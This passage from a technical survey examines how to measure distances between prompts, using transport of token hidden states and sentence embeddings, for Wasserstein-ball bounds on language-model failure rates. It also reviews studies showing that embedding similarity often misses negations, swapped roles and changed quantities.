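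Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, use these clouds to compare text generated by a language model with real text. They use a transformer because, in their words, sequences of tokens have "no natural semantic ground metric". They give each token's hidden state equal weight. Comparing two clouds is then the same kind of problem as computing Word Mover's Distance, with hidden states in place of word vectors.

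The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the linear programme. It projects both clouds onto a random line, so that every token becomes a number. On a line, the optimal plan pairs the numbers in sorted order, smallest with smallest, so finding it only requires sorting. For example, suppose the tokens of one text land at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and those of another at 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. The paired differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their mean square is about 0.037. Averaging this mean square over many lines and taking the square root gives the distance. If the texts differ in length, one can match equal fractions of the two clouds instead of single tokens.

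The transport described so far moves the tokens of one text to those of another and yields a cost c(x, y). Comparing two distributions of prompts requires a second transport problem, which moves whole texts. SOL simplifies this problem by slicing too. For each line, it treats a text's sorted projected tokens as a curve and reduces the curve to a single number by taking a weighted average with random weights, which may be negative. The two collections of texts become two lists of numbers, and pairing them in sorted order gives the optimal matching. Repeating this with many lines and sets of weights gives the double-sliced distance that SOL reports.

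The failure-rate formula needs a cost between two prompts, and the inner distance between token clouds can supply it. SOL's own output compares two collections, such as the prompts from January and those from June. A radius taken from that output could be too small to cover the drift between the collections, because SOL can match the texts differently for every slice, while a transport plan uses a single matching. The SOL value therefore never exceeds the root-mean-square cost of the best plan, computed with the cost that SOL assigns to a pair of single texts, and may be well below that cost.

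Kornhardt and colleagues prove that SOL is zero only between identical collections, provided that the transformer never maps two texts to the same final state. Shuffling a text's tokens increases the distance, as it should. They consider it an advantage that reordered sentences such as "cat on a mat" and "mat under a cat" stay close together. This is less clearly an advantage for prompts, since swapping two names in a word problem can change the answer.

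The choice of transformer also affects the distance. In a causal transformer, each state depends only on its own token and those before it, so changing the first word of a prompt can alter every state that follows, while changing the last word alters hardly any. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the position of a change matters much less with Dream, a model whose states depend on the text in both directions, and they recommend it partly for that reason. Dream is slower, however. On one high-end graphics card, computing the hidden states took 376 seconds with Dream and 71 with GPT-2 Large, after which comparing 5,000 texts took about one second. A search that tries thousands of rewordings of every prompt would have to run the transformer on each one, whereas computing Levenshtein distance only requires filling in a table.

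## Distances between sentence embeddings and hidden states

A sentence encoder reduces a text to one vector, its sentence embedding. Comparing two texts then takes a single subtraction, whereas comparing their sets of token states requires solving a transport problem. A good encoder can also place "How do I close a frozen program?" near "An app has stopped responding. What is the way to shut it down?", although at least 31 character edits separate them.

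### From a text to one vector

Most sentence encoders pool a transformer's hidden states into one vector. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares averaging the token states, taking the state of an extra token that the model adds to every text, and taking the state of a random token. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) averages the hidden states over the last few layers and the final part of the text, because later tokens in a causal transformer carry more of the preceding context. It then divides the average by its norm, which puts every text on a sphere of radius 1.

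Transformers learn by predicting tokens, and this doesn't directly reward placing similar texts together. Developers of sentence encoders therefore add training on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its rewording. In the common contrastive version, the loss for a text x with partner x⁺ is

**−log [ exp(cos(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(x, x_j)/τ) ]**

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the sum runs over the partner and some unrelated texts, and τ is a small positive number. If τ is 0.05, the partner has a cosine of 0.8 with x, and the only unrelated text has a cosine of 0.3, the loss is about 0.00005. Cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same loss, because only the difference between them matters.

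The training thus rewards ranking the partner ahead of other texts but does little to fix the absolute distances. A radius of 0.1 cannot be interpreted until the tester has checked which rewordings lie that far apart. The training pairs also determine which texts the encoder treats as similar. An encoder for web search learns to place a question near a passage that answers it, even though the passage is not a rewording of the question.

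### Cosine, angle and Euclidean distance

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors u and v of length 1, multiplying out the squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance gives

**‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2(1 − cosine)**

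| Angle between the vectors | Cosine | 1 − cosine | Euclidean distance | Angle in radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.765 | 0.785 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.571 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3.142 |

Software libraries often call 1 − cosine the "cosine distance", but it violates the triangle inequality. For unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586, which is less than the distance of 1 from the first to the third. Euclidean distance satisfies the inequality, and in this example 0.765 + 0.765 = 1.530 is more than 1.414. The angle between vectors also satisfies it, with equality here because 45 + 45 = 90.

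The failure-rate formula doesn't require the triangle inequality, so 1 − cosine is a permissible transport cost. But a tester who adds up successive drifts measured this way can underestimate the total. Two drifts of 0.1 total at most 0.2 under a metric, but can total 0.38 under 1 − cosine, because a drift of 0.1 is a turn of about 26 degrees and two such turns in the same direction make a turn of about 52 degrees.

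All three measures rank pairs of texts in the same order. If the tester limits how far each prompt may move, converting that limit from one measure to another does not change the worst-case rate. If the tester limits the average distance instead, the choice of measure affects the result. Suppose one prompt has a cosine of 0.98 with its nearest failing text and another has a cosine of 0.5. Under 1 − cosine, the distances are 0.02 and 0.5, so the second is 25 times the first. Under Euclidean distance, they are 0.2 and 1, so the second is 5 times the first.

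### Whether cosine measures shared content

Nastase and Merlo tested the assumption that vectors close in cosine hold similar information. They computed the three vectors described above for the same sentences in four BERT-family models, which are older transformers whose states depend on the text both before and after each token. They trained simple linear classifiers on each kind of vector to solve 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. If the assumption held, kinds of vector that are close in cosine would do about equally well on these tasks.

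The results were often the opposite. The table compares scores for the average of the token states and the state of the extra token on one determiner-noun agreement task ("this book", "these books").

| Model | Cosine between the two vectors | Score with the average | Score with the extra token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | near 0 | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| DeBERTa | near 0 | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| RoBERTa | very high | 0.644 | 0.336 |

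Nastase and Merlo also trained a system to detect the phrase structure of a sentence from one kind of vector and ran it on another kind. This worked well with Electra, although the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles. They conclude that linguistic information is encoded in weighted combinations of coordinates, which cosine misses because it gives every coordinate the same weight.

Nastase and Merlo's experiments show that a high cosine alone is weak evidence that two vectors support the same conclusions, so the chosen encoder needs its own tests, for example with negated questions and swapped roles. The experiments don't show that a modern encoder gives bad distances between prompts. They compare different vectors for one sentence, whereas a transport cost compares the same kind of vector for two sentences. They also exclude generative models and encoders trained for similarity,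 which a tester would normally choose. Nastase and Merlo also examined Euclidean distance and found that it added no insight.

### Different texts with the same embedding

The cost c(x, y) = ‖e(x) − e(y)‖, where e(x) is the embedding of text x, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. If two different texts share an embedding, however, it is only a pseudometric. Such collisions occur in ordinary use. Many encoders accept a limited number of tokens and drop the rest. If a user pastes a long report and puts a question after it, the question may be cut off, in which case every question about that report has the same embedding. An encoder that converts its input to lower case gives "US" and "us" the same embedding.

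Two texts with the same embedding are at distance zero, so the worst-case failure rate can exceed the nominal rate even at radius zero, as with Word Mover's Distance. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts fail and that 50 others each share an embedding with some failing text. The nominal rate is then 2%, and the worst-case rate at radius zero is 7%.

Adding a small edit term repairs the definition:

**c(x, y) = ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ + η · Lev(x, y), with η > 0**

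Both terms obey the triangle inequality, so their sum does too, and the sum is zero only between identical texts. Every prompt that doesn't fail is now at least η away from any prompt that does. At radius δ, the worst-case failure rate exceeds the nominal rate by at most δ/η, so the two rates are equal at radius zero.

This may help less than it seems to. If η is 0.001 and the 50 colliding prompts are each 20 edits from failure, moving one of them to failure covers a distance of 0.02, and moving all of them uses 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of the radius. The rate is therefore 7% again at a radius of only 0.001. A larger η moves the jump to a larger radius, but it also puts faithful rewordings farther from the original. With η at 0.01, a rewording of 60 edits adds 0.6 to the encoder's distance. If the collisions come from a short input limit, an encoder that accepts longer texts is the better remedy.

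### The least failure rate a bounded distance allows

Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so an embedding distance has a maximum, as a normalised edit distance does. Call the largest distance between any two permitted texts D and the nominal failure rate p₀. Suppose that the model fails on at least one permitted text, y. Moving a share q of the prompts to y costs at most qD, so a radius of δ is enough to move a share δ/D. If the shift takes this share from prompts that don't yet fail, the failure rate rises by δ/D, or to 100% if fewer such prompts remain. Hence

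**worst-case failure rate ≥ min(1, p₀ + δ/D)**

With p₀ = 1%, δ = 0.2 and D = 2, the rate is at least 11%. This lower bound is the same whether the model fails on one obscure permitted text or on half of the permitted texts.

The floor on the worst-case failure rate follows from comparing embedding distance with a cruder cost. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, uses a cost of 1 for moving between any two different groups of users. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. If three groups go from 50%, 30% and 20% of users to 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.1, the share of users who would have to change groups. Applied to texts, this all-or-nothing cost makes every failing text equally near, so the worst-case rate is exactly p₀ + δ, up to 100%.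 An embedding distance never exceeds D times the all-or-nothing cost, so an embedding radius of δ includes every distribution within an all-or-nothing radius of δ/D, and the worst-case rate is at least p₀ + δ/D, up to 100%.

The floor is higher if the encoder puts all texts close together. Nastase and Merlo cite several studies in which the token vectors of language models lie in a narrow cone. If the embeddings of any two permitted texts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, D would be at most 1, and the floor in the example would be at least 21%.

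It also limits how much rewording a useful bound can cover. Suppose a typical faithful rewording has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.447. Covering one such rewording of every prompt requires a radius of 0.447, and with D = 2 the worst-case rate is then at least 22 percentage points above the nominal rate. Covering rewordings of 5% of prompts requires a radius of about 0.022, and the worst-case rate is then at least about one percentage point above the nominal rate.

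Limiting how far each prompt can move avoids the floor, because no prompt can then be moved the full distance D. The edit term lowers the floor by increasing D. With η at 0.001 and prompts of up to 3,000 characters, D rises from 2 to at most 5, so the guaranteed increase can fall from δ/2 to δ/5.

### A different encoder gives a different ball

Switching encoders changes the distances between the permitted texts but not which texts are permitted. In this invented example, no tested prompt fails and the radius is 0.02.

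| Share of prompts | Distance to failure, encoder 1 | Distance to failure, encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 78% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With encoder 1, moving the 2% group uses 0.004 of the budget, and the remaining 0.016 moves another 3.2% of prompts, so the worst-case rate is 5.2%. With encoder 2, the whole budget is used to move half of the 20% group, so the rate is 10%. As with characters and words, rescaling the radius wouldn't remove the difference in which prompts are most at risk.

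Liang and Li detect machine-written text from pooled hidden states, after adding a learned vector to the states to separate machine-written from human-written text better. They compared several language models as the source of the states. With Falcon-7B, a randomly chosen machine-written text scored above a randomly chosen human-written one 99.96% of the time. With Mistral-7B the figure was 68.52%, where 50% is chance. The experiment measures how well the vectors separate the two kinds of text, not the distances between prompts, but it shows that two models of the same size can represent the same texts very differently.

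A published failure rate needs to come with the encoder's exact version, the pooling method, the input limit and whether the vectors are normalized to length 1. The tester could also use the tested model's hidden states, on the assumption that they are more closely related to what makes it fail. That assumption would need its own check. As with token counts, using the same radius for two models would then no longer give them the same test.

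### Balls of texts and balls of vectors

A ball defined by c(x, y) = ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ contains only distributions over texts, and the encoder only sets the distances between those texts. One can also define the ball over vectors, so that it contains every distribution of vectors within an average distance of δ from the embeddings of the tested prompts. Jian and Yang take this approach during training, adding a small vector to each prompt's embedding to make the loss as high as possible. A vector can move a tiny step in any direction, so one can follow the gradient of the loss instead of trying one rewording after another.

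Most vectors in even a tiny ball don't correspond to any text, because the ball contains infinitely many vectors and there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. A failure at a vector that matches no text may never occur in use.

A vector ball can still provide an upper limit for the text ball, provided that the vector alone determines whether a text fails. A text then fails exactly when its embedding lies in a set B of failing vectors. Shifting texts by an average distance of at most δ moves their embeddings by the same average distance and produces the same failure rate. The vector ball therefore contains a counterpart of every distribution in the text ball, so its worst-case rate is at least as high. It may be much higher because the vector ball can also include distributions over vectors that no text produces.

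The detector by Liang and Li meets the condition. It computes a score from the vector, flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, and uses nothing else about the text. They bound the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags after the distribution of their vectors has shifted by an average Euclidean distance of at most δ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that:

- the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance
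- the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts before the shift
- another 2% score within 0.5 of the threshold
- δ is 0.01

A text with a lower score than these must move more than 0.25 to cross the threshold. If texts move 0.01 on average, at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of them can move that far. The error rate after the shift is therefore at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7%, plus a small allowance because the threshold was set on a finite sample.

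Blanchet and Murthy's formula gives a limit at least as low from the same information. At λ = 4, the term λδ also contributes 4%, but a text below the threshold counts only partly, depending on how far below it is. If the scores of the 2% group are spread evenly over the interval, the group contributes at most 1%, and the limit falls to 6%.

Language models rarely meet the condition, because the vector would have to determine both the output and whether that output is right. When a model answers with a single letter, it computes the letter's probability from the final hidden state of the last prompt token. This vector therefore determines the output, but not necessarily which letter is correct, since that depends on the wording of the question. The condition is easier to meet for needless refusals, because if every permitted text is harmless, every refusal is a failure.

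An embedding from an outside encoder doesn't even determine the output, because the tested model receives the tokens, not the embedding. Two texts with the same embedding can get different answers. The bound would still hold if a tester counted a vector as failing whenever any failing text produces it, but finding all those vectors requires finding all the failing texts, which is the original problem. Training a classifier to predict failures from embeddings doesn't help either, because the vector ball would then limit how often the classifier predicts a failure, and the model could fail where the classifier predicts none.

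### What published Wasserstein results move

Several papers combine Wasserstein balls with language models, and their guarantees are easy to confuse with the bounds described here. Most of these papers are about training on human preferences, where each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such records without a separate reward model.

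*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to allowing the texts themselves to change. Its Wasserstein ball contains distributions over whole records, so the prompt, the responses and the label can all change. The definition works with any metric on records, so it doesn't settle how the distance for rewording a prompt should compare with the distance for reversing a label. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising term, the paper proves that the parameters estimated from n records approach the ideal robust parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many records. The theorem doesn't bound a failure rate.

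Jian and Yang use separate radii for shifts in the prompt embeddings, the preference labels and the mix of user groups, so they don't need a single distance between records. Their convergence theorem has the same exponent, but n is now the size of the smallest group. The theorem also concerns the parameters. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* lists similar work by Sahu and Wells on REBEL, another preference-training method.

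*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball of distributions over single numbers. Each number is the gap between the model's implied rewards for the preferred and rejected responses in a record, and a shift moves these gaps "in gap space rather than in token space". The loss for a gap ξ is log(1 + e^(−ξ)), which changes by at most 1 when the gap changes by 1. The worst-case average loss at radius ε is therefore the current average plus ε. For three records with gaps of 2, 0.5 and −1, the average loss is 0.638, and the worst case at a radius of 0.1 is 0.738. Shifts approach this value as they move a smaller share of the gaps further below zero.

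This result is exact and needs no distance between texts, but without one it doesn't cover a stated amount of rewording. Connecting rewording to the gap would require a number L such that changing a text by a distance of 1 changes the gap by at most L. A text radius of δ would then correspond to a gap radius of at most Lδ. Chu and colleagues start from the gaps, so their proof doesn't require L.

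Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, move tasks. Their prompts consist of N numerical examples of a linear relationship, followed by a new input for which the model must predict the output. Each task is a vector of d regression weights, and the ball contains distributions of these vectors. For a simplified transformer with one layer, they bound the worst-case prediction error by

**nominal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N**

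where ρ is the radius, m is the size of each attention head, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. They infer that the tolerated radius grows with the square root of m, so heads four times as large would allow about twice the radius. The bound supports this only while its ρ² term is small, because that term doesn't shrink as m grows. In their synthetic experiments, the tolerated radius grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Experiments on 21 pretrained language models gave only qualitative support. The radius is in units of regression weights, so it doesn't correspond to any amount of rewording, and the title's claim about safety doesn't extend to ordinary prompts without further argument.

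None of these results bounds how often a language model gives wrong answers after its users' wording drifts. The closest is Liang and Li's bound on the error rate of a detector that classifies each text using a single vector.

Other robust methods for prompts and fine-tuning use divergences, which need no distance between texts. Xu and colleagues also offer a version of their method with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) divides each response generated during training into spans and gives more weight to spans with high losses. In the version with a χ² divergence of radius ρ, the worst average loss is at most the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation. For example, if the mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3, the radius of 0.1 used in the paper's experiments would give a bound of 0.595. The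 calculation uses losses that training already computes, and the paper's two versions took 16% and 17% longer to train than the method they build on. The largest gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 4.4 percentage points.

The type of ball a paper names doesn't always show whether its method changes the texts or only their weights. Li describes a KL ball in most of *DRO-InstructZero*, but the implementation details mention a Wasserstein ball. In either case, the algorithm only reweights the tasks and doesn't change their texts.

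*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, states that one limitation of robust preference training is that the transport cost may not reflect what people regard as similar.

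## Testing whether a distance tracks meaning

A radius can represent an amount of harmless rewording only if the chosen distance is small for harmless changes and larger for changes of meaning. A tester can check this with pairs of texts and human judges, without running the language model under test.

### The procedure

1. Before computing any distance, write down which changes should be cheap, such as typing errors, line breaks and rewordings by people who don't know the technical terms.
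2. Take a sample of real prompts and make versions of each that contain only those changes.
3. Make other versions of the same prompts that mean something else, for example by adding a negation, swapping who does what to whom, or changing a number.
4. Have people who haven't seen the distances judge whether each version means the same as the original, and relabel or drop pairs accordingly.
5. Compute the distance for every pair. Then compare each meaning-preserving pair with each meaning-changing pair and count how often the preserving one has the lower distance.
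6. Repeat the count for short and long prompts, for each kind of change, and for each encoder under consideration.

The share in step 5 is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is 1 if every change that preserves meaning has a smaller distance than every change that alters it, about 0.5 if the distances are unrelated to meaning, and 0 if the ranking is fully reversed. Ties count as half.

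The table shows this calculation for character edits, using three changes that preserve meaning and three that alter it. A cell holds 1 if the meaning-preserving change in its row takes fewer edits than the meaning-altering change in its column.

| | "12 apples" to "13 apples" (1 edit) | "safe" to "not safe" (4 edits) | "dog bites man" to "man bites dog" (6 edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "frozen" to "frozn" (1 edit) | ½ | 1 | 1 |
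| "dose" to "does" (2 edits) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The frozen-program question, fully reworded (at least 31 edits) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cells add up to 4.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.5. The two typing errors alone would give an AUROC of 4.5/6 = 0.75, and the reworded question alone would give 0. Step 6 separates the kinds of change because a single AUROC for a mixed collection depends mostly on how much of each kind it contains.

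AUROC compares pairs from different prompts. Triplet accuracy compares distances only within a prompt and measures how often the prompt lies closer to its own rewording than to its own altered version. Both are worth computing. Triplet accuracy removes the effect of differences between prompts, such as length, but AUROC also tests whether distances are comparable from one prompt to the next. They need to be, because a Wasserstein ball has one budget for all prompts.

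### Asking people whether the meaning survived

The wording of the question to the judges matters a lot. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replaced words in film and business reviews with supposed synonyms to see whether a classifier's verdict changed. Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" the two versions were. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. The two programs' changes averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

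Both programs had automatic similarity limits, which were evidently too loose. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter ones, raising the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for the vectors of swapped words and 0.98 for sentence embeddings. They also added a grammar checker. Average ratings for one of the programs rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18.

They kept limits on edit distance separate from limits on meaning, since readers can often understand a misspelled sentence that is many edits from the original. A tester who cares about typing errors needs an edit limit, but it can't replace a judgement about meaning.

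Later work confirmed the problem and widened the range of rewordings. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) found that human judges rejected up to 70% of the variants that automatic checks had passed as meaning the same. The rewordings studied in 2020 changed single words, but language models can now rewrite whole sentences. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used a language model to reword standard test sentences, with an average of 0.81 word edits per word of the longer text. The same model, used separately as a judge, rated the rewordings 4.26 out of 5 for preserved meaning, and three other models gave ratings between 4.22 and 4.68. An edit limit tight enough to exclude an added "not" would exclude nearly all of these rewordings. The threshold of 0.98 doesn't carry over either, because Morris and colleagues tuned it on word swaps.

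Model judges are cheap enough to score thousands of pairs, but a tester first has to check their scores against human judgments. Frank and Afli compared three candidate judges with existing human similarity scores. The average correlation was above 0.8 for texts of under ten words and 0.64 for texts of twenty words or more. Many real prompts are longer than twenty words, so human judges are most needed for the texts that take them the most time to judge.

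### Negations, swapped roles and other small edits

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose encoders with a procedure similar to the one above. Cao took sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity and added a simple negation of the first sentence, as in "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether the first sentence was closer to its partner or to its negation.

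| Human rating of the original pair (0 to 1) | Share of cases in which the negation lay closer than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different topics or little in common) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly or fully equivalent) | 23% |

The 99% isn't a defect in a transport cost, because a question and its negation share a subject, and most testers would want them closer together than two unrelated questions. The last row is the one that matters for the bound, because there the partner is a faithful restatement. The encoders got about a quarter of those comparisons wrong. The best encoder was right in 84% of cases and the worst in 73%.

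Cao's harder test combined negations with antonyms, so that "not closed" had to match "open". The encoder had to pick the true restatement out of three candidates. The eight small encoders averaged 59%, where guessing would give 33%. A much larger encoder built on a language model reached 82%, but two others of that type did no better than the small encoders' average, so a tester can't assume that a larger encoder will do better.

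Negation is only one way to change a meaning. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, made five kinds of edit to a graph of who does what to whom, then used a text generator to turn each edited graph back into a sentence. They compared the distance from the original to this altered sentence with the distance to a true paraphrase. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed in 98 to 100% of cases that the meaning had changed. Across 29 encoders, the altered sentence was at least as close as the paraphrase in these shares of cases:

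| Edit | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "near" becomes "far from" | 31% |
| Negation | "you need" becomes "you don't need" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake" | 21% |
| Removed element | "not known" becomes "known" | 10% |
| More general word | "sold" becomes "gave up" | 9% |

The two lowest figures need careful interpretation because Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that a separate model classed as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence, so the set contained few mild losses of detail. With subtler changes, the best encoder's triplet accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.73, though the encoders ranked in nearly the same order. That order agreed only moderately with the ranking on a popular general benchmark for encoders (a rank correlation of 0.54). The benchmark's top encoder came 19th out of 29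 in this test, so a leaderboard is a poor substitute for running the test.

These distinctions are harder to detect in longer texts. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either one article or one "not" at a random place in a sentence, so the two edits were equally large. They measured how much the two resulting distributions of cosine similarity overlapped, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical distributions. For a Dutch encoder on Dutch web text, the overlap rose from 0.09 on short sentences to 0.29 on the full collection. For a multilingual encoder on English text, it rose from 0.36 to 0.56. Averaging over tokens gives a single "not" less weight in a longer text.

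Inserting words at random also produces ungrammatical sentences, so some of the movement may come from the bad grammar. The overlap score doesn't show the direction of an error. With FastText, an older method, sentences with an added "not" stayed closer to the original than sentences with an added article. The overlap score was 0.67, whereas an AUROC would have fallen below 0.5.

### How word overlap distorts the test

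The *Sentence Smith* results differ greatly between two collections of paraphrases. Li and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The encoder LaBSE reached a triplet accuracy of 0.97 in the collection where paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.90 with the originals, but only 0.55 in the one where the average was 0.40. Li and colleagues produced the altered sentences in the same way for both collections, and the main difference was how freely the paraphrases were worded.

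*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) is an audit that isolates this effect. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, while a faithful rewording replaces nearly every word. "Which of these foods is safe for dogs?" and its negation share eight of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.89. The frozen-program question and its rewording share none. In a test set written naturally, pairs with different meanings therefore overlap more than pairs with the same meaning. A distance that responds only to wording will score close to 0 on such a set, and so may one that also responds to meaning.

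Frias wrote four versions of each original, crossing meaning with wording to separate the two influences. The invented sentences below show the design for "Store the vaccine below 8 degrees."

| | Close wording (overlap 0.71) | Distant wording (overlap 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Keep the vaccine below 8 degrees. | Refrigerate these doses so they never get warmer than 8 °C. |
| Opposite instruction | Store the vaccine above 8 degrees. | Warm these doses so they never get colder than 8 °C. |

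The naive test compares the bottom-left cell with the top-right cell. The matched test compares the two cells within each column, where the overlap is the same. The audit used 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was about whether two hypotheses differ, and the other was about whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias ran the pairs through nine configurations of seven encoders.

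In the naive comparison, a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 cases, one for each combination of configuration and original. The restatements moved it 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. With word overlap matched, reversals moved the embedding further on average in 29 of 36 comparisons, one for each combination of configuration, task and column. The AUROC under the naive design was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task and at most 0.04 in the rest, compared with 0.44 to 0.815 under the matched design.

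The matched result still supports the claim that embeddings carry information about reversals. The two best encoders distinguished total reversals from close paraphrases with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 when both had an overlap of about 0.72. The common view that embeddings miss negation may owe a lot to test sets written naturally, without matching overlap. Frias briefly treated the 180 out of 180 result as a main finding, but withdrew that interpretation after a critical review showed that the comparison had mismatched overlap.

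However, each cell holds only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the best AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. A single language model wrote all the pairs as short software or clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The 36 comparisons reuse the same sentences and some of the same encoders, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent trials would. The better results also hold for only some encoders. The encoder used in the software that Frias audited was still at chance in the matched test, with 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

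### Why a threshold can still pass a reversal

Software developers use cosine thresholds to decide whether a cached answer fits a new question or whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. These checks accept every text within a fixed distance of the original. A Wasserstein ball that limits how far each prompt can move does the same, so it has the same faults.

Even an encoder that ranks meanings correctly at matched overlap responds more strongly to wording than to meaning. Frias held meaning fixed and measured how well cosine separated close from distant wording. The AUROC was at least 0.975 for every configuration. The cutoff that best separated the same instruction from the opposite one therefore depended on the overlap, shifting by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine between the two columns, with a median of 0.26. A single cutoff is either too strict for free rewordings or too lenient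 for small edits.

Frias tested five thresholds, taken from existing software and vendor advice, on every configuration and task. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faithful versions accepted and the share of changed versions rejected) was 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the 90 results was 0.70.

A check in actual use did worse. It was meant to flag any rewritten instruction whose cosine fell below 0.60, but it missed all 56 changes of meaning that Frias tried, none of which scored below 0.832. In an instruction about patients with chest tightness, for example, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96. The check also accepted all 15 faithful rewordings, whose cosines ran from 0.869 to 0.993 and overlapped almost completely with those of the changes in meaning. Raising the cutoff would not have fixed this, because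 even the best cutoff, chosen using the test data, gave a balanced accuracy below 0.58.

The AUROC here was about 0.44 for negations. It was lower for changed quantities (0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another) and for "must" weakened to "should" (0 and 0.125). These sets had the natural imbalance in wording, which lowers all the figures. Still, the distance did worse on quantities than on negations, which is a concern for anyone testing prompts that contain doses or sums, because *Sentence Smith* has no edit for numbers and Cao's test has only negations.

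### Whether a better encoder fixes it

Frias tried the obvious repairs and recorded the expected results beforehand. Replacing the encoder with a better one from the matched test, while keeping the threshold rule, scored 0.485 on one set of texts and 0.433 on a second set written separately. A rule that used both cosine and word overlap scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second. Word overlap in the faithful rewordings ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the correction learned from one writer's habits failed on another's. A tester should therefore get at least some of the pairs from someone who had no part in choosing the distance.

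Cao had more success with a smaller adjustment, which leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a learned weight. Coordinates that help put restatements closer than negations get more weight. This raised the average accuracy on simple negations from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. The same weights added only 2.4 points on the harder test with antonyms, while weights learned from 200 examples of the harder kind added 14.5. As with the failed repairs, the adjustment worked best on the kind of change it was fitted to.

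Retraining the encoder itself is riskier. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, fine-tuned four encoders on questions and passages, with and without near-misses such as sentences with negation, swapped roles or altered spatial relations. Adding near-misses, which made up about a fifth of the training examples, reduced a standard score for finding relevant documents by 8 to 9% on three small encoders and by 40% on a larger one. It did move negated and spatially altered sentences away from the originals, but it did not clearly separate sentences with swapped roles.

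A transport cost doesn't have to retrieve documents, so the drop in retrieval isn't itself an objection. It would be an objection if the same training also pushed faithful rewordings apart, which the experiment didn't measure. That seems a real possibility, because the "matching" text in the near-miss examples was the original sentence itself. These examples trained the encoder to push altered sentences away, but not to keep reworded ones close. Each training run lasted only about four minutes, so the results don't rule out a better training method.

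Ralev and colleagues suggest keeping the embedding unchanged and using a second model to identify near-misses. This model takes as input the similarities between all pairs of tokens in the two texts. A small transformer trained this way gave near-misses much lower scores. A simpler rule, which matches each token to its most similar counterpart, did not, although it ranked documents well. In a Wasserstein bound, the second model could help decide which texts a prompt may become, and the distance would then order the remaining texts.

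### What a failed test means for a bound

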